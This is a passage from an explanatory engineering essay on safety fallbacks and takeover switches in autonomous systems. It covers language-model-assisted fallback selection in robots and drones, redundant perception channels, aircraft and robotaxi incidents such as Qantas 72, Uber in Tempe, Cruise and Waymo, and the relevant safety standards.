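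The cruise control's selection rule may explain its result. The learned controller drove while the gap to the car ahead was above a threshold, and the traditional controller took over below it to reduce the average error. This put the traditional controller, which had more violations, in charge when the cars were closest.

In the fuel system, switching at random every second did much worse than using either controller alone, like the alternating matrices in the earlier example. Switching every 0.1 seconds caused no violations there, perhaps because switching that fast has nearly the same effect as averaging.

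In all three systems, falling back on the traditional controller when in doubt would have been a mistake. This doesn't refute the default rule, because that rule requires a verified safety controller and these traditional controllers weren't verified. The falsification tools were also designed for traditional controllers and may miss failures of learned ones. The benchmark also doesn't test unfamiliar situations, since the researchers wrote the selection rules after testing the same systems.

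### Language models that choose the fallback

A language model has learned from far more than one machine's tests, so it may connect a burning roof with danger even if no drone encountered one in testing. A vision-language model can do the same from images. The main obstacle is time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that such models control, warns that the time spent on a diagnosis may cause the collision the diagnosis was meant to prevent. Some methods it covers skip the diagnosis. One moves a robot back to a safe state as soon as it gets stuck, and another produces a warning signal in under 100 milliseconds.

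#### Keeping the options open

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast novelty detector with a slow language model. When the detector raises an alarm, the language model chooses where the machine should retreat. Meanwhile, the planner, AESOP, keeps several retreats within reach. It plans a drone's path 4 seconds ahead, on the assumption that the language model responds within 1.5 seconds.

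This is a planned version of the third option, because while the drone waits, it follows a path that doesn't yet commit it to one retreat. If the answer takes longer than assumed, the drone may no longer be able to reach some of the retreats. The model also has to choose from retreats that people defined in advance, and all of them may be unsuitable in a new situation.

#### Reasoning in advance

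Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, do the slow reasoning before the alarm. While their drone flies normally, a vision-language model marks possible landing places in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs. Another model lists general dangers, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". A third program turns descriptions into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. The system, called FORTRESS, treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer to one of the dangers than nearly all known safe descriptions are. A robot using FORTRESS accepted a person and a ladder separately but avoided a person standing on a ladder.

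On the drone, marking landing places took about 6 seconds and listing dangers took between 4 and 16 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, the drone only had to check places against the list, which took 0.011 seconds, and plan a path, which took 1.28 seconds on average. This is a large improvement, but a car at 20 m/s travels 25.6 metres in 1.28 seconds, slightly more than its braking distance.

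In simulation, FORTRESS found a safe plan for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. Ganai and colleagues attribute the failures to unsafe objects on every roof. A planner based on AESOP flew too close to hazards such as a fire engine or a rooftop party because it did not consider what the objects meant. Another method kept its distance from every object and often found no plan.

Recognising danger was less reliable on a real robot. In a room under construction, the best of three programs for comparing meanings detected 82% of unsafe descriptions, and the other two detected 59% and 51%. The program that detected 59% did best on invented descriptions of boats, detecting 97%, so engineers can't assume that a program that works well in one setting will work well in a new one. The vision-language model also sometimes marked landing places near people or cars. FORTRESS checks these places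 again before using them, but the check depends on object detectors that are less accurate at long range. FORTRESS's safety distances are also fixed and don't account for wind or slippery ground.

#### Choosing a path for a boat

Christensen and colleagues adapted this approach to a small vessel that a human operator supervises from shore. After an alarm, a vision-language model receives a camera image marked with numbered paths through open water. It chooses a path for the vessel to follow, or has it stay in place, until the operator takes over. They cite experiments on automated inland vessels in which operators needed more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simple scenarios.

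The best model chose an acceptable action in 68% of the 40 scenes, compared with 45% for always staying in place and 50% for always taking the path furthest to starboard. With so few scenes, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 52% to 80% for the model and from 31% to 60% for staying in place. Christensen and colleagues picked this model as the best of about 20 models and settings on the same scenes, which probably inflates its score. The model took 16 seconds to answer. A faster setting took under 7 seconds and chose an acceptable action in 60% of scenes.

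The models were better at describing hazards than at choosing a path. Another language model scored their descriptions against human-written answers, and the best scored 0.87 out of 1. Small, inconspicuous hazards caused most of the failures. Across all the models, 64% of the answers about a diver's flag, which warns of people under water, fell in the lowest quarter of scores, compared with 1% of the answers about fires. Some answers gave sensible general advice, such as slowing down, without recognising the flag. An operator who reads such an answer may think the model has understood the scene.

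In simulations of ten fire scenes, the vessel was on average 0.3 metres closer to the fire after 10 seconds and 3.5 metres further away after a minute. The researchers also completed five runs on the water with a diver's flag. They raised the alarm by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. These runs show that the parts work together, but they don't measure how often the system chooses well. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate.

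#### Judging one plan is not comparing two

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a vision-language model in a monitor that checks whether the performance controller's plan is safe. The model receives a camera image with the planned path drawn on it, and the monitor outputs "safe", "unsafe" or both. The monitor is designed to keep the probability of missing an unsafe plan below a limit the user sets, with as few false alarms as possible.

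Outputting both labels is a useful way to express doubt, but the monitor estimates only whether the performance controller's plan leads to a collision. Even if that plan is unsafe, braking may be worse, so the switch would have to assess the safety controller's plan in the same way before comparing the two.

### When redundant channels disagree

Törngren and colleagues ask what a car should do when two channels examine the same road and reach different conclusions. The cautious answer is to treat every reported obstacle as real, but then the car brakes for both channels' false alarms.

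The loss comparison gives a better answer if the error rates are known. Suppose an obstacle is present in 1% of cases. A learned detector misses 1% of obstacles and reports one on 0.1% of clear roads. A lidar detector misses 2% and reports one on 1% of clear roads. If their errors are independent, the probability that an obstacle is really there depends on which detector reports it:

- If only the lidar detector reports an obstacle, the probability is about 1%.
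- If only the learned detector reports one, the probability is about 17%.

With the losses assumed earlier, the expected loss from driving on is about 1 unit in the first case and 17 in the second. The expected loss from braking is 0.5 units on an empty road and 12.1 with a lorry close behind. The car should therefore brake in both cases if the road behind is empty, but only in response to the learned detector's report if a lorry is close behind. But in an unfamiliar situation, the error rates may be wrong, and both detectors may have trouble for the same reason.

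A third channel could break the tie by voting, but two learned channels with similar training data might make the same mistake and outvote a geometric detector that is right. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving*, an industry working group compared designs for highly automated cars and preferred those that give the channels different roles, with one driving, another checking it, and a third providing a fallback. The group considers making the channels independent enough a key challenge.

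Törngren and colleagues also give the two channels different roles. The main channel sends the safety channel its planned path, the objects it has detected and reports on its own health. If the traffic becomes dangerous, the main channel gets the first chance to perform a safety manoeuvre. The safety channel takes over if the main channel reports a fault, departs from its own plan or fails to respond to the danger. The system can therefore choose which channel acts without first deciding which one has the correct view of the road. But the safety channel must judge when the traffic is dangerous, and Törngren and colleagues found it hard to write conditions that cover every relevant hazard. Their paper describes the problem and a design but reports no experiments.

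*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) treats disagreement itself as a warning. One monitor compares the outputs of different perception models. Another checks whether the scene contains objects unlike those in the training data, and if so, it switches the car to a geometric detector that uses no AI. This applies the default rule to perception instead of control, and it fails if the geometric detector also misdetects the unfamiliar object. Both monitors record the sensor data for engineers to study and use in retraining. The recording doesn't help the car at the time, but it can make the same situation familiar to later versions of the software.

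## Takeovers in aircraft and cars in service

Few machines in service follow the Simplex design exactly, but many aircraft and cars have a function that overrides the normal controller, or a fallback for when it can't continue. Their rescues and accidents show how well the four premises hold in practice: that one of the controllers is always safe, that the switch selects the safe one, that it does so in time, and that the handover does no harm.

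### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The pilot is usually the performance controller of an F-16 fighter. A hard turn can drain the blood from a pilot's brain, and an unconscious or disoriented pilot may fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The safety controller is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) describes its inputs as a digital terrain database and the aircraft's position and velocity. If these indicate an imminent crash, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, without needing to determine why the pilot is flying at the ground.

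Timing a takeover is hard because fighter pilots often dive and fly low on purpose. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why the designers ranked avoiding needless interventions above saving the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they found the right moment by having test pilots fly towards the ground at many dive and bank angles. The pilots disliked getting closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the engineers set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of "available reaction time" remain. By then only the computer can still save the aircraft. It pulls up at 5 G, five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

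"Available reaction time" presumably means the time left until a pull-up would come too late, not the time until impact. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s sinks 177 metres every second and needs about 450 metres of height for a 5-G pull-up. The system would therefore act between 44 and 141 metres above the last recoverable height, or roughly 490 to 590 metres above the ground. In two rescues that Popular Science describes, it engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet (790 and 1,220 metres), which would fit steeper or faster dives.

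Taking over late also prevents most false alarms. A pilot who is in control will normally have pulled up already, so getting this close to the ground is good evidence that the pilot isn't in control. But it leaves the system very little room for error. In the example, a 50-metre error in the terrain data would use up the whole of the smallest margin.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, probably because the counts were made at different dates. Counting a rescue as a save requires a judgment about what would have happened without the system. In the two rescues above, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped, but the Air Force Safety Center judged that their own actions would have come too late. Air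 Combat Command describes a clearer case, in which a student fainted in a turn of more than 8 G and fell below 4,400 feet. His instructor could see that he had less than four seconds to live. The aircraft then rolled upright, climbed and levelled off.

The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this kind, which it says account for 75% of F-16 fatalities. Checking the 98% figure would require a count of the aircraft that crashed while the system was working, as well as the number of saves. Neither organisation reports the number of needless pull-ups alongside its number of saves. A 2015 Air Force case study found that test pilots' trust in the system depended partly on its avoiding needless pull-ups, so the engineers clearly worked on the problem, but how often they occur in service remains an open question.

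For this single danger, the design satisfies all four premises about as well as any system in use. Climbing is almost always safe, the takeover lasts seconds, and the pilot then gets control back. The first premise would still fail if a mast were missing from the terrain database or a damaged aircraft couldn't pull 5 G.

### Qantas Flight 72

In October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to output false values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down with a command that lasted less than two seconds. The movement threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling, FlightGlobal reported. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) in *In-flight upset* (2011). A milder nose-down command followed nearly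 three minutes after the first.

The false values included the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the computers lower the nose to reduce it. The ATSB established in an interim report that the angle was normal on this flight and that the other two units were measuring it correctly. The faulty unit didn't mark its data as invalid. The computers' filter for false values generally worked very well, but it could fail when one unit produced several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. After a first spike, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, and a second spike arriving as that period ended could get through.

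The second premise failed here because the aircraft was flying safely when a protection function overrode it to avoid a danger that didn't exist. The aircraft had three sensors, but the filter still allowed one of them to trigger the manoeuvre alone. The manufacturer's safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered frequent spikes from a single unit. The fourth premise also failed, since even a two-second takeover was long enough to injure people.

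Airbus redesigned the algorithm. Investigators never found out what had set off the spikes, which Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* attributes only to a rare "internal or external trigger event". Airbus didn't need to know the cause to make the repair, because the new algorithm only has to reject the false data.

This is also one of the few incidents where the fleet's total flight hours are known, so its rate can be estimated. It was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Taken at face value, that rate is about 36 times the level of one in a billion per flight hour that civil aviation uses for its most severe failures. But a single event is weak evidence about a rate, and the 95% interval runs from about one in 5 million hours to one in 1.1 billion.

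### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel as the last safeguard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

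The sensors had detected the woman in good time, but the software kept reclassifying her. As IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains, the software treated her as a new object after each change and discarded its record of her previous movement, so it couldn't calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Whenever it classified her as "unknown", it treated her as stationary.

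*Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (Insurance Journal, 2018) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that the software determined the car needed to brake hard about 1.3 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 19 m/s (69 km/h), so it was then about 25 metres from the point of impact. The car in the earlier braking examples would need 23 metres to stop from that speed. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so a collision was probably unavoidable by then, but braking could have made it much slower.

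Two engineering choices kept the car from braking. First, Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking system whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber told the NTSB that this was meant to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and IEEE Spectrum adds that the Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Second, a function called "action suppression" held back emergency manoeuvres for one second in case the alarm was false. After that delay, the car in this calculation has about 6 metres left, and full braking over that distance slows it only to about 60 km/h.

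Uber's engineers and the F-16's both worried that a safety function might intervene when nobody needed it. The F-16 team measured when pilots normally act and set the takeover after that moment but before the last one at which the aircraft could still recover. Uber's delay used up the time in which braking would have worked. Uber assumed that the operator would step in, but she wasn't watching the road, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. The third premise therefore failed, and the first was already doubtful because Uber had turned off one safety controller and left the other to an operator who had almost nothing to do.

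Uber suspended its tests and later made changes, which the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists. It removed action suppression, so the software could brake even when it was too late to avoid a crash, and it kept the Volvo's own braking system active. In a letter to the federal road safety regulator, the NTSB (2019) recommended requiring companies that test such cars on public roads to submit an assessment of their own safety measures.

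### The Cruise car that pulled over

An automated car that can't continue its trip enters a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere out of the way. The roadside is generally better than a traffic lane, so many are designed to look for a place to pull over first. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise moved to pull over while a woman was underneath it.

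Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi's software then classified the event as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injuring her (Fortune, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent traced the decision to pull over to three errors (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). The software had lost track of where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and about the car's own position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

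The second premise failed when the car was already carrying out a safe action, stopping at once, and the software replaced it with another fallback, pulling over. The rule "when in doubt, use the safety controller" would not have determined which to choose, because both are safety-controller actions. Which one was safe depended on whether somebody was under the car, and few automated cars have a sensor that covers that area.

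After a collision, a car's sensors may be damaged or out of position and the scene no longer resembles ordinary traffic, so the car perceives its surroundings least reliably when it has to choose its next manoeuvre. Staying still would often be the better default, except in places such as a railway crossing. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. California had already suspended the company's permits, and Cruise later ended its robotaxi service.

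### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker for confirmation first. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, leaving cars waiting in the road for an answer.

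The most detailed account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which cites Waymo's own figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, nearly twice per car on average. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on. Most of the others must have needed somebody to fetch them, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 retrievals.

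Some of the stops caused harm. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another got in the way of firefighters at the burning substation, and a third blocked a fire engine on its way to a different fire. One public transport vehicle was stuck behind a Waymo for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to the company's hotline. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

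#### Why a fallback for one car failed for hundreds

Waiting for confirmation is a cautious and reasonable fallback for a single car, because other drivers steer round it and a remote worker soon answers. But Waymo's cars shared a pool of remote workers, so the fallback worked only while few cars needed help at once. Waymo told a hearing, covered in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, that about 70 people assist its entire fleet at any moment. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars.

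Suppose that on a normal day each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average 25 cars then need help at once, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 workers are far more than enough. Suppose the power cut raises the share to 10% for the 829 cars in the area. Those cars need 83 workers, and the rest of the fleet needs another 17. With 70 available, the queue grows for as long as the outage lasts. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why years of normal operation gave no warning. The calculation for a normal day assumes that cars need help independently, which is no longer true when a power cut affects every car in the area at once.

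According to CBS News, the mobile network also failed during the same event, and cars lost contact with the company, which was their fallback. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the event was a shared cause, because it left the cars needing help and also kept them from getting it.

Smith, a law professor, noticed in images from that evening that robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. He pointed out on the Stanford CIS site that this is hard to clear up if the software and the remote staff treat every car separately. A safety argument that considers one car at a time leaves out this kind of harm. It also leaves out what happened with the ambulance, because a stationary car has not hit anybody.

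#### Who should have taken over

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. Suspension works as a takeover of the whole fleet. Firefighters set out for the substation at 2:18 p.m., but Waymo didn't suspend its service until 5:55 p.m. Most reports of stranded cars came in between 6 and 8 p.m., because the cars still had to get off the road after the suspension.

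Experts drew opposite conclusions about the remote staff. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should regulate remote operation and require a backup for it. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a network and that regulators had caused the problem by requiring a connection. The 7,000 crossings give his view some support, but somebody would have to examine the confirmation requests one by one to know how many were unnecessary. Waymo told the state regulator that it can't always tell without such a review whether a stopped car needed the help it got.

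Waymo now sends its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This moves decisions from the fallback to the performance controller, which is sensible if that controller handles dark junctions as well as the 7,000 crossings suggest. The company also told the city's supervisors that it had trained more hotline staff and introduced a system for ranking urgent problems. These changes help with power cuts, but an earthquake would also bring blocked roads and fires, and the performance controller may not be the safer choice in those conditions.

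### Closed roads and floods in 2026

The power cut involved cars that stopped too readily. In 2026, Waymo's more serious trouble came from cars that kept going.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in April and May, several Waymo cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. One passenger said his car passed warning signs and lights and then sped up, with the police behind it. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in four cities and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars. In November, after the corrections, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. Another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling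 its cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company also suspended freeway trips in other states and, on 20 November, recalled its cars again, this time over closed lanes and junctions where police direct traffic.

In these cases the second premise probably failed because no fallback took over when one was needed. Public accounts don't establish whether the software failed to detect the signs or misinterpreted them. Stopping might not have been safe either, because a car that detects a closure late, at freeway speed, can only keep driving towards road workers or stop in a live traffic lane.

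Construction zones are also common and foreseeable. After May they were a known hazardous scenario in the sense of ISO 21448, and engineers had put a specific correction in place, yet the problem returned within half a year. Keeping the cars off freeways works more reliably because it removes the situations instead of relying on any controller to handle them, but it makes the taxi less useful.

Waymo used the same method during a storm on 18 November. It had paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were driving into flooded streets. This time, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, it monitored the forecast, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at about 11 a.m. Two cars still got stuck, and one of them blocked a flooded junction. That is a far better result than on the evening of the power cut,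 although Waymo had no forecast to warn it of the substation fire.

### What the rules require of a fallback

For aircraft, the standard closest to the two-controller design is ASTM F3269, which ASTM International last revised substantially in 2021. It applies runtime assurance to functions that are too complex to verify by the usual methods. Engineers must develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function with a rigour that matches the harm a failure could cause, but can apply less rigour to the complex function. This is strong coverage, but the standard is voluntary unless an aviation authority accepts or demands it. Designers must also show that the limits are in the right place and that the monitor's data are good, unlike the data on Flight 72.

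UL 4600, an American standard for automated vehicles whose drafting Koopman led, requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. An independent assessor checks it. The standard does not prescribe a particular fallback, but it contains long lists of topics that the argument has to address, including faults, degraded operation and what happens after a collision. These lists make it harder to overlook a person under the car, though the result depends on how well the developer and the assessor think the case through.

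UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads with a driver on board. If the system can't continue, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, it starts a "minimal risk manoeuvre", switching on the hazard lights and bringing the car to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It may start the manoeuvre at once in a severe failure, and may brake harder if a collision is imminent. At the highest permitted speed of 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s². So if the driver doesn't respond, the system has to keep driving acceptably for about half a kilometre after the signal.

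Once the car has stopped, it may not move off again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the vehicle is next started. This is a latched switch, and it would have prevented the Cruise car's second manoeuvre. The rule suits a car with a driver, but an empty robotaxi would have to stay where it stopped until somebody came to fetch it, which was the problem in December 2025. The UN's vehicle regulators have also drafted wider rules for automated driving that cover driverless cars and rely more on safety cases and on monitoring cars in service.

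All of these requirements concern one vehicle at a time. Since the power cut, California has also set requirements for a company's whole operation, including its staff. Its DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and those on emergency response came into force on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must now answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also order cars out of an emergency area, and the cars have two minutes to leave, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Nobody has yet tested these requirements in a citywide emergency, and a company could meet them on ordinary days with a hotline that fails when hundreds of cars need help at once.

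### What incident counts leave out

These cases show that each kind of failure can happen, but they are very little help in estimating how often, because most are reported without a total, such as miles driven or hours flown, to divide by. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while the crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Both can be true because the company put more cars on the road. If a fleet drives five times as far and has three times as many accidents, its accident rate falls by 40%.

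The numerators are unreliable as well. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents with automated cars on the day of the power cut, against six on the Saturday before. It considers the 42 a serious undercount, because staff in an emergency help people before filling in forms. Companies also have reasons to withhold their figures. Waymo at first claimed confidentiality for its stoppage data, then released three figures voluntarily. At the city's hearing it still declined to state how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Cruise initially told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it had then dragged her. The later investigation also needs some care, because the law firm behind it had both Cruise and General Motors as clients (Smith, 2024).

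The largest gap in the public record is takeovers that worked. The record consists mostly of failures, because there is usually no report when a car brakes for a real obstacle and nobody is hurt. This makes a switch hard to judge, since ten harmful takeovers would be an excellent result if it had also prevented 900 crashes and a terrible one if it had prevented five. California's new requirement to report incidents within 72 hours will improve the count of failures but not of successes.

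The F-16 is an exception because its successful takeovers are easy to recognise. An unconscious pilot in a dive will almost certainly die unless something intervenes. It is harder to tell whether a robotaxi needed its safety controller to brake for a shape at the roadside. The performance controller might have stopped in time too, or the shape might have been a bag. To find out, engineers would have to replay the moment in a simulator with the safety controller switched off, and the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.
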